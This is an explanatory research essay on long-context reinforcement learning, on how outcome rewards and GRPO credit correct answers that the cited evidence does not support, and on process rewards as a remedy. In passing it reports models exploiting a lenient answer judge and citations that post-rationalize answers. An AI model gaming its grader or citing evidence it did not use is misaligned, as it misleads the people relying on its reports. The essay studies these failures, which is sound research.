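# Ungrounded Correct Answers in Long-Context Reinforcement Learning, and Process-Level Credit as a Remedy

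## Long documents, reinforcement learning and rewards for the final answer

Long-context reinforcement learning trains language models to answer questions about long documents. The model attempts each question several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes those with higher grades more likely. In most systems the grade depends only on the final answer and is called an outcome reward.

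*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a reward for the final answer can miss. A model correctly answers "3 channels", but the passage it cites is about MrBeast, an American YouTube star, while the answer depends on an Indian channel. An outcome reward gives this attempt full marks, and training then makes the model more likely to do the same again. The attempt is an ungrounded correct answer, meaning a correct final answer that the evidence the model found does not support. There are several kinds of ungrounded correct answers, and since 2025 researchers have proposed process rewards, which grade what the model did before answering, as a remedy.

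### The task

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The documents discussed here run from about ten thousand tokens to more than a hundred thousand, and the few sentences that matter can be anywhere in them.

*QwenLong-L1* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains a good example. The model receives about four hundred numbered passages from an energy company's financial filings and is asked for the total capital cost of a bond issue, which is the cost of the offering plus the first year's interest. Passage 128 gives the size of the issue, $300 million, and the interest rate, 8%. Passage 129 gives a discount of $7.5 million and expenses of $0.9 million. The answer is 7.5 + 0.9 + 24.0 = 32.4 million dollars. Passages 128 and 129 form an evidence set, which is the set of passages a reader needs together to answer the question.

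Most of the other passages are about the same company's money, so many of them look relevant. Those that look relevant but do not support the right answer are called distractors. Passage 130 correctly says that interest is payable twice a year from October 2011, but this detail misled the 14-billion-parameter model that Wan and colleagues started from, which got the first year's interest wrong. A version trained on worked solutions from a stronger model did even worse, because it kept returning to unrelated passages until it hit its limit of 10,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model also got sidetracked at first, but it checked its work and reached 32.4.

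Researchers rarely have thousands of questions like this one, so they often make long documents out of short ones. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from several texts, and mix the original texts with documents from other questions until the total reaches about 16,000 tokens. Guan and colleagues pad theirs to between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A longer document isn't necessarily harder, because padding from other questions is probably easier to dismiss than neighbouring pages of one company's accounts.

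*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) splits the task into two steps, in which the model must first select a subset of the document's chunks and then produce an answer from that subset. In ordinary training, the model writes one continuous response without separating these steps, and its selection of evidence is visible at best in what it quotes.

### Rollouts, groups and advantages

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's output against a known right answer, so no person has to judge each response. The method had its first big successes in mathematics and programming, where answers depend mostly on what the model has already learned. Questions about a long document also require the model to find the relevant information in the text.

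During training, the model receives the document and the question and writes a complete response, including its reasoning, called a rollout. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, rollouts for the same question usually differ. The trainers sample a group of rollouts (eight in the systems of Wan, Wang and Chen and their colleagues, six in that of Guan and colleagues), give each a reward of 1 or 0, and adjust the model's weights.

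The adjustment needs a standard of comparison, because a reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its standard from a second network that learns to predict the reward to come. This network is typically about as large as the model itself, and Wan and colleagues judged it too expensive to train on long inputs, since the cost of a model's attention mechanism grows with the square of the input's length. They used group-based methods instead, chiefly GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. GRPO has no second network. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

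$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and A_i is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update.

If a group of eight rollouts has four right answers and four wrong ones, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

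*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. If only one rollout in eight is right, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The one success then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven failures get about −0.38 each. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether the model found the evidence or got lucky.

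If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing and the computing time spent on it is wasted. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. Wang and colleagues had another model try each candidate question eight times and removed those it always or never got right, which cut the set from 277,000 questions to 72,000.

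### One number for every token

An advantage belongs to a whole rollout, but the update acts on tokens. When the reward covers only the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Writing A_{i,t} for the advantage of the token at position t in rollout i, the rule is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For each token, the training objective multiplies this value by the ratio of the token's probability under the model being updated to its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Maximising the objective raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any ratio far from 1 in a single round. Some systems also penalise drift from a reference model, but neither method distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

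Suppose the group of eight rollouts above was answering the question about channels. Three of the four correct rollouts quote the passage on the Indian channel, and the fourth quotes the one on MrBeast. Every token in all four gets +1, including the irrelevant quotation. Suppose also that one of the four wrong rollouts quotes the passage on the Indian channel and then miscounts. Every token in that rollout gets −1, including the relevant quotation.

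Wrong rollouts in long-document work often seem to contain good steps. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), which describes the successor to Wan and colleagues' system, used ROUGE-L, a standard overlap score, to measure how much wording right and wrong responses share. The score was 27.7 on competition mathematics, with questions of about 180 tokens, and 45.4 on questions about financial reports, with inputs of about 20,000 tokens. The paper's explanation is that all the responses draw on the same document, so a wrong response often contains many correct steps. Shared wording is a crude proxy for shared correctness, since two responses can copy the same useless paragraph, but the paper supports its explanation with worked examples. It calls the difficulty a problem of credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step contributed to the result.

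GRPO can still be useful despite these problems. Over many groups, a habit that leads to right answers more often than its alternatives will receive more positive updates than negative ones. If quoting the right passage usually helps, outcome rewards should favour it on average. How strong that tendency is and when it fails are empirical questions.

### How a program decides that an answer is right

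In mathematics, the checker can often compare two numbers. A correct answer about a document may be written in several ways, such as "3", "three" or "3 channels". Every checker involves a tradeoff between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones.

QwenLong-L1 is the early outcome-only system against which later work defines itself, and Wan and colleagues combined two checks in it. The prompt tells the model to finish with "Therefore, the answer is", followed by its answer. A rule extracts what comes after those words and tests whether it matches the reference answer exactly, character for character. Separately, a judge, which is a language model used for grading, decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The reward is the larger of the two results:

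$$r = \max(r_{\text{rule}}, r_{\text{judge}})$$

An answer is therefore rewarded if either the exact match or the judge accepts it. The judge accepts correct answers that the exact match would reject for their phrasing, but any wrong answer it accepts is also rewarded.

The judge has only 1.5 billion parameters because Wan and colleagues considered the comparison easy. It receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, with instructions to decide whether the two answers are equivalent without trying to solve the problem. It receives neither the document nor the model's reasoning, so making it more accurate would not help with grounding. Even a perfect judge with these inputs would pass the MrBeast attempt.

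Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of running a judge, and the openings it leaves for the model to game the reward. Their rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer as a substring, or if the reference answer contains it. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four different checkers and compared average scores on five question-answering sets:

| Checker used in training | Average score |
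|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference (F1) | 65.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.2 |
| Exact match | 69.2 |
| Two-way substring match | 72.4 |

The choice of checker moved the average by seven points, which matters when judging a new reward that claims a gain of two or three. Substring matching beats exact matching almost entirely because of two of the five sets, NarrativeQA and QASPER. On the other three, the two rules score within a point of each other. However, the substring rule as written would accept "3" when the reference is "13", and it would accept an answer that lists several candidates as long as one is right.

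*QwenLong-L1.5* combines the approaches. A rule checks whether the model's output contains the reference answer, and a much larger judge evaluates the outputs that fail this check. Guan and colleagues use a judge for the answer part of their reward. None of these checks assesses what the model writes before its answer.

### What outcome-only training achieved

QwenLong-L1 did improve its models. Wan and colleagues trained on about 1,600 questions: 600 numerical questions on financial documents, 600 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote about real documents, and 400 multi-hop questions. After a warm-up on worked solutions, they ran reinforcement learning in two phases, first with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens and then up to 60,000. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 68.7 after the warm-up and to 70.7 after reinforcement learning,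 so reinforcement learning accounts for roughly two of the five points gained.

Wan and colleagues also reported that grounding behaviour increased during training. They had a language model count the places where a response turns back to the document, with phrases such as "Let me look through the provided text". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the count only measures how often the model consults the text, and a model can do that and still go wrong, as in the MrBeast example. In the same experiment, training on worked solutions also increased these behaviours, without a matching gain in scores.

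### The benchmarks

Studies of process rewards repeatedly use five test sets. The reported scores are for final answers, so a higher score does not by itself show better use of evidence.

- LongBench v2, by Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Guessing scores 25%, human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, and five models that never saw the documents scored between 26% and 33%.
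- RULER, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), is a synthetic benchmark of adjustable length with 13 tasks. Its question-answering part, often called RULER-QA, hides the paragraphs that contain the answer among others from the same dataset.
- LongReason is a synthetic multiple-choice benchmark for reasoning at controlled lengths, which Chen and colleagues run at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.
- MuSiQue consists of multi-hop questions whose evidence lies in several paragraphs. Wan, Wang and Guan and their colleagues all train on MuSiQue questions as well as testing on them, so gains there partly reflect practice on the same type of question.
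- FRAMES has 824 multi-hop questions on Wikipedia topics such as history, sport and science, with inputs that average about 16,000 tokens in Wan and colleagues' version.

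## What makes a correct answer ungrounded

The MrBeast answer is an easy case because the passage the model quoted has nothing to do with the question. It is harder when a model quotes only part of the evidence it needs, or quotes the right passage but does not use it. Telling these cases apart requires three separate tests: whether the quoted passages are enough to reach the answer (sufficiency), whether the answer needs every one of them (necessity), and whether the model's answer depended on them (dependence).

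### Sufficiency, necessity and dependence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a search program gives a model a few passages along with the question. It calls the passages sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

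This definition doesn't mention the right answer, so a passage that states a falsehood can still be sufficient. Grounding is stricter because it requires the passages to support the particular answer the model gave. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) applies this stricter rule in its benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Each evidence set must entail the answer and contain no superfluous pages.

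Minimality requires each quoted passage to be necessary, meaning that removing it would remove a step towards the answer. Without a requirement like this, a model could always pass the sufficiency test by quoting the whole document.

The idea of dependence comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which calls a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model got the answer from the document or already knew it and looked for something to cite.

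The bond question from the previous section shows how the tests come apart. Passage 128 gives the size of the issue and the interest rate, passage 129 gives the discount and expenses, and passage 130 gives the payment dates. Here are four imaginary responses, all with the correct answer of 32.4 million dollars:

| Response | Sufficient? | All necessary? | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes 128 and 129 and does the sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
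| Quotes 128, 129 and 130 and does the sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quotes only 129 and recalls the interest from memory | No | Yes | Partly |
| Quotes 128 and 129 but recalls the total from memory | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the response that quotes just passage 129 is an ungrounded correct answer, because its evidence doesn't support the total. An unnecessary quotation makes an answer more tedious to check but doesn't undermine the answer. The response that recalls the total is supported but not fully grounded, because the model didn't use what it quoted.

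Researchers often merge sufficiency and necessity into one number. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* scores cited pages by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited pages that are in the listed evidence set) and recall (the share of that set the model cited). Quoting all three bond passages gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. Quoting passage 129 alone gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The two F1 scores are fairly close, although only the first response quotes all the evidence it needs.

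### Four cases, two rewards

An answer can be right or wrong, and the evidence for it can be sufficient or insufficient. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports counts for all four combinations from an experiment with Qwen3-32B. The model was given a small table of five candidates and had to say whether exactly one qualified. The table was missing one entry that could change the answer. The model could look up this entry with a single tool call, and its instructions told it not to assume anything. Each puzzle had two versions that looked the same to the model but differed in the missing entry, which made the tempting answer right in one version and wrong in the other.

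The 64 cases that needed the missing entry came out as follows:

| | Evidence sufficient | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 43 | 11 |
| **Answer wrong** | 0 | 10 |

An outcome reward would score the 11 answers that were right by accident the same as the 43 that the model had checked. The paired versions should produce about as many right guesses as wrong ones, so the split of 11 to 10 doesn't show how often guesses succeed elsewhere. Models also differ in how often they guess. In a larger run of similar puzzles, Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 responses, while Gemma 4 looked up the entry every time.

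An outcome reward also gives the same 0 to a model that finds every passage it needs but reasons badly as to one that finds nothing. This experiment produced no wrong answers with sufficient evidence, but Guan and colleagues sorted the mistakes that a model trained with an outcome reward made on LongBench v2. Failed or partial retrieval accounted for 17.7%, and faulty reasoning from correct evidence for 20.7%.

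### Routes to a right answer without the evidence

Luck is only one way a model can produce an ungrounded correct answer, though Guan and colleagues call such answers "lucky guesses". Joren and colleagues examined correct answers that models gave when the passages were insufficient, and listed eight explanations, including chance, memory, inference from partial evidence and mistakes by the grading models.

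Chance matters most when the question limits the possible answers. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of questions with four options. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark on long online discussions, compares accuracy on the same questions with and without their four options, and reports that it was 7.6 points lower without them. Some of that gap probably comes from the extra difficulty of wording an answer, so it isn't a clean measure of guessing.

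Willingness to guess can also raise a model's score. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about novels, giving each model three retrieved chunks of the book and letting it decline to answer. Models that were wrong more often when they answered tended to score higher overall, which Du and colleagues attribute to occasional lucky guesses.

A language model can also answer correctly from memory rather than by luck. Before any reinforcement learning, it is pretrained on an enormous amount of text, which may include the facts in question or even the document itself. GPT-5, for example, correctly gave 1934 as the year the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened, without seeing the PDF that the question was about. Such an answer is reliable in a sense, but the model didn't use the document to reach it.

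Answers that the model reaches by combining partial evidence with an inference are the hardest to classify. One of Joren and colleagues' examples asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Most people would infer that automatically. Another example asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The passages list the actresses but not their roles, so the model must supply the fact that the question asks for. A strict grader would call both answers ungrounded. A sensible rule would let the model rely on ordinary language, arithmetic and common sense, but not on its own knowledge of specific facts that the document was supposed to provide. Even with such a rule,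 careful graders will sometimes disagree about borderline cases.

The MrBeast answer is ungrounded in another way, because the model picks the wrong entity and happens to find the right value. This is presumably more common when the answers are small numbers, years, or yes and no, since many things share them. The model has read a passage and may well have reasoned correctly from it, so the response looks more careful than a blind guess.

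Finally, a lenient checker such as the substring rule can accept a wrong answer. Such answers belong here because the training algorithm receives only the reward, which doesn't distinguish them from other accepted answers.

### Hard cases

If the model already knows a fact and also quotes the passage that states it, its correct answer isn't ungrounded, because the evidence is sufficient. But the response doesn't show whether the model used the passage. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the passage to test this. A model that relied on it should then change its answer or turn to other evidence.

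Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *LastingBench*. They rewrote the key passages to contradict what models already knew, for example changing "Dubai" to "Mars". Most models' scores fell, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. They also kept the text and changed the question so that the old answer should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the altered HotpotQA questions, and Qwen3-32B to 21%.

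These results show that memory influences answers, but not that the models ignored the original passages. A model might rely on a document that agrees with its training and discount one that puts a city on Mars. Consistent with this, scores fell less when Fang and colleagues substituted random alternative answers instead of strongly contradictory ones. If the aim is an answer that a reader can check, it is enough for the model to recall the fact from training and quote the right passage. Dependence on the document matters more when the document may differ from what the model learned, as with an amended contract.

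A model may quote a sufficient passage that the annotators didn't list. Company filings often repeat a figure in several places, so this must happen quite a lot. The answer is still grounded, because sufficiency depends only on what the passage says, but an overlap score would mark the quotation as wrong. *VisProve* (2026), which covers questions about scientific documents, gives the example of a model that read a chart correctly but cited the prose next to it. If that prose also states the value, the citation is fine. *VisProve* therefore cautions that a mismatch with the annotated evidence doesn't rule out other valid support.

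The most awkward case is a model that settles on an answer and then finds the right passage to quote, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Guan and colleagues require the quotation to come first, but this doesn't rule out post-rationalization, because a model can already favor an answer before it writes anything.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) improves a test for this by Wallat and colleagues. A model answers a question from five short passages and cites one of them for each sentence. The experimenters then copy four consecutive words of a sentence into a passage that the model didn't cite for it, and run the model again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the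 same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still there.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. Other researchers had trained three search agents from this model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents had similar rates. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so outcome rewards did not raise or lower the rate much.

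Wallat and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 57%, for the comparable condition. They used a different model and counted only cases where the old statement reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Both figures need some caution, because the copied words make the doctored passage state part of the answer, so citing it is somewhat reasonable. The test still shows that a citation can follow surface wording, and that a grader who reads only the response cannot notice this.

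### How many correct answers are guesses?

A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose a language model properly solves a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. The share of correct answers that are guesses is then

$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k+(1-k)\,g}$$

If the model solves a fifth of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, k is 0.2 and g is 0.25. Proper solutions make up 20% of all responses and successful guesses make up 0.8 × 0.25, which is also 20%. Half of the correct answers are guesses. Other values give:

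| Share solved (k) | g = 0.05 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Guesses matter most on questions that are hard for the model but easy to guess. A guess is much less likely to be correct on an open question with many possible answers than on a multiple-choice one.

Withholding the document and counting the answers that are still correct gives a rough estimate of g. The results vary widely between benchmarks. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote texts containing new or obscure knowledge, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks without those texts. For *RECON* (2026), 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%) were answered correctly by at least two of three models without the case files. On the PDF benchmark, six models scored between 9.1% and 15.2% without the documents. About 3 points of these scores would come from guessing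 on questions with two possible answers, and most of the rest from memory.

Higher figures are common. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, average accuracy on questions about a single document was 73% with the document and 31% without it. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which covers documents that change over time, classifies 33.9% of its material as known without any context. Du and colleagues had a model write 11,584 questions about novels and discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, which removed most of them. Even on the 1,124 that passed all their checks, the best score without the book was 11.7%.

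The multi-hop sets that Guan and colleagues test on are of particular interest here. Fang and colleagues measured how often models matched the reference answer exactly with no documents at all:

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 28% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 41% | 27% |

*LongBench* (2023), which supplied these versions of the questions, already reported that GPT-3.5 scored 31.7 on HotpotQA without the documents and 51.6 with them. MuSiQue questions are harder to answer without the documents, perhaps because each one combines simpler, tightly linked questions.

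If a is the accuracy with the document, the model above implies k = (a − g)/(1 − g). GPT-4o scored 50.1% on LongBench v2 with the documents and 33.1% without, according to Bai and colleagues, so k is about 0.25 and about half of its correct answers would be guessed or recalled from memory. Qwen3-32B scored 64% and 26% on HotpotQA, which puts that share at about one in five. If a model scored 80% on the PDF benchmark with the documents and matched GPT-5's 15.2% without them, the share would be below 5%. The GPT-4o figures date from 2024, and a stronger model would have a lower share unless its memory had improved as much as its reading.

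These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. The formula assumes that questions are equally easy to guess whether or not the model can solve them. If the model mostly remembers facts it could also find in the document, the formula overstates the problem.

However, a model with half of the evidence guesses much better than a model with none. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, and many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that models could answer with no passages. Another model labeled whether the passages were sufficient and was right 93% of the time, so some passages labeled insufficient were probably sufficient. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that a model that fails without the text can still benefit from having seen it in training when it is given the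 text.

Instructions also change the result. The PDF benchmark instructed its six models to guess, while *RECON* instructed its models to abstain when unsure. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Claude averaged 25.9% without documents, partly because it often declined to answer, but it scored highest of all the models when a search program supplied passages.

Inspecting the evidence behind each correct answer avoids these problems, but the few such counts disagree widely. *EviDial* (2026) reports an audit of 42 judgements about depression that three models all got right. Only 8 had sufficient evidence for the label, 28 had partial evidence or none, and 6 had evidence against it. Asking for a decisive quotation before the judgement didn't help, because often there was none. Sufficient evidence was more common for questions about long documents, which normally do have an answer in the text. In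 Guan and colleagues' human check, even the model trained with an outcome reward had sufficient evidence for about 93% of the correct answers sampled.

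## Whether rewarding only the answer teaches guessing

A common argument for process rewards is that outcome rewards teach models to guess. If that is right, even a small share of ungrounded correct answers is a concern, because training will increase it. The argument has three premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a right guess earns as much as a right answer drawn from the evidence.
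2. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a right guess reinforces everything the model wrote before it.
3. Guesses are right often enough for this to happen regularly.

The conclusion that training makes guessing more common doesn't follow yet, because training also pushes against every guess that fails. The premises about the reward and the advantage are true by construction, and how often guesses succeed depends on the question. Whether guessing becomes more common depends on how the successes and failures balance, and on how guessing compares with whatever else the model does on the same question.

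### Why reading should win on average

The best reply to the argument comes from mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, note that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. They prove that GRPO therefore favors sound reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The same proof works if we replace sound and flawed reasoning with grounded and ungrounded rollouts.

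Suppose that a share q of the rollouts for a question are grounded and that these are right with probability a_g. The rest are ungrounded and right with probability a_u. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is

$$\mu = q\,a_g + (1-q)\,a_u$$

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. In a large group, the average advantage of the grounded rollouts is therefore

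$$a_g - \mu = (1-q)(a_g - a_u)$$

and that of the ungrounded ones is

$$a_u - \mu = -q\,(a_g - a_u)$$

If a_g is greater than a_u, grounded rollouts have a positive average and ungrounded ones a negative average, whatever q is. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these averages but not their signs.

Take a question with four options, where a grounded rollout is right 80% of the time and a guess 25% of the time:

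| Grounded share (q) | Mean reward | Average advantage, grounded | Average advantage, guesses | Groups of eight with no grounded rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | +0.275 | −0.275 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.44 | −0.11 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.261 | +0.539 | −0.011 | 85% |

When q is 0.2, a right guess gets 1 − 0.36 = +0.64, so the argument is right that training reinforces it. But a wrong guess gets −0.36, and wrong guesses are three times as common, so the average over all guesses is 0.25 × 0.64 − 0.75 × 0.36 = −0.11.

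So the simple version of the argument is wrong. Rewarding some guesses isn't the same as rewarding guessing.

The theorem applies to any trait that makes right answers more likely, not just to reasoning. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why responses get longer during training. If long responses are right more often than short ones, GRPO favors length. It would likewise favor picking the longest option in a multiple-choice question if that option tended to be right.

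### What happened in mathematics

To test their claim, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Earlier work had used Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer, and found that untrained models catch up with trained ones when K is large. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's correct answers were accidental, so they counted an attempt as correct only if an 8-billion-parameter judge also approved the reasoning.

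With this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The suspicion that some correct answers are accidental is plausible, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On easier problem sets the trained model's lead was less clear, and on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, it showed no improvement.

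They also repeated the training themselves and tracked what share of the right answers had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. But it rose slowly, and on hard questions it rose more slowly than the share of answers that were right. On easier questions, which the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, almost all answers were right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

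That last result fits the theory poorly. Wen and colleagues expected flawed reasoning to become less successful as training went on, which would widen the gap between a_g and a_u. But if nearly every answer is right and many are badly reasoned, flawed reasoning must be succeeding almost as often as sound reasoning. The gap is then close to zero, so training hardly discourages the flaws. The judge may have been too strict, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times per response and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

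### When grounded rollouts are rare

The table above also shows how weak the correction can be. When only 2% of rollouts are grounded, the advantage of a guess averages −0.011, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. At that level of noise, it takes about 1,500 guesses for the average to be one standard error below zero. When 20% are grounded, it takes about 15.

Grounded rollouts have a larger average advantage when they are rare, but not large enough to make up for their rarity. The total push towards grounding is this advantage times q, the share of rollouts that are grounded. It is 0.088 when q is 0.2 and 0.011 when q is 0.02. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that the learning signal for an individual passage nearly vanishes when the model rarely finds the other passages it needs.

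When q is 0.02, about 85% of groups of eight contain only guesses. Most of these groups still produce an update, because eight guesses have a 90% chance of including both right and wrong answers. The update favors the guesses that happened to be right, but it can't favor reading over guessing, because no answer in the group came from reading.

If success is pure chance, such updates should roughly cancel out over many questions. But if the wording of a question hints at its answer, the model can learn to use the hint. This seems the most plausible way for an outcome reward to teach guessing, because the model gets better at guessing. As a_u rises, the gap shrinks, and the model has less incentive to read.

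Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can eliminate a useful habit that starts out rare. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books using search tools. The model could keep only a small part of a book in view, so it needed to save notes before clearing its context and continuing. At first, only about 6% of its attempts contained valid notes. With reinforcement learning alone, it almost completely stopped clearing its context within 20 steps and finished with 57.5% accuracy. When they first trained it on about 6,000 worked examples with notes, the habit survived reinforcement learning and accuracy reached 66.3%.

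Note-taking is not the same as grounding, and the early notes may not have helped at the time because they were often near-copies of each other. But the training removed a habit that would have helped later.

### When guessing pays

Wen and colleagues' reply fails outright if ungrounded rollouts are right at least as often as grounded ones. If the two rates are equal, training favors neither kind of rollout. If the ungrounded rate, a_u, is higher, the signs reverse and training favors guessing.

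This can happen when the reading is hard. A small model might find the right financial passages but get the calculation right only 20% of the time, while guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. With q at 0.2, grounded rollouts average −0.04 and guesses +0.01. The model would learn to skip a calculation it might have mastered with practice.

Memory can have the same effect. A model may recall a famous fact correctly 90% of the time but find it only 80% of the time in a long document full of distractors. A loose checker can also accept ungrounded answers. Zhang and colleagues often saw their model exploit the judge in early experiments, so they now screen each answer for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length before grading it.

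Wen and colleagues concede that their assumption may not always hold. A bias from pretraining can happen to produce right answers, and training may then reinforce it.

A few such questions probably won't spoil a whole training set. Suppose q is 0.2 and a_g is 0.8 for every question. On a question where memory succeeds 90% of the time, the push is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.016. On an open question where guesses succeed 5% of the time, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.05) = +0.12. If the model learns one habit for both kinds of question, it would take more than seven memory questions to cancel the push from one open question.

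Partial evidence is probably a more common problem than perfect memory. The highest rate that Joren and colleagues found with insufficient passages was 0.62. If a_u is that high and a_g is 0.8, reading still does better, but the gap is only 0.18, a third of the gap in the four-option example.

### Answer-only training on long documents

The best case for outcome rewards on long documents is LoongRL, in which Wang and colleagues changed the questions instead of scoring the process. Their method, KeyChain, hides the real question inside the document. The model gets a 32-character starting code, which is paired in the text with another code, and so on until the last code leads to the question. Other chains lead to other questions from the dataset. The model has to follow the right chain, then find the evidence and answer.

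They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of KeyChain questions, ordinary multi-hop questions, simple retrieval tasks and mathematics, and then repeated the training with ordinary questions in place of the KeyChain ones:

| Test set | Untrained | Trained without KeyChain | Trained with KeyChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.5 | 84.7 | 91.1 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 |
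| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| QASPER | 46.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| Average | 48.9 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter version's score rose from 53.1 to 74.2. The training questions came from the same three multi-hop datasets as the first three test sets, but scores on NarrativeQA and QASPER also rose, by 14 and 18 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens rose from 69.4 to 76.8, although the training inputs were far shorter.

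Guessing from memory probably doesn't explain gains this large. In Fang and colleagues' test without documents, the same untrained model correctly answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions and even fewer of the MuSiQue ones. Even if the trained model still answered all of those from memory, most of its right answers must have come from somewhere else, most likely the documents.

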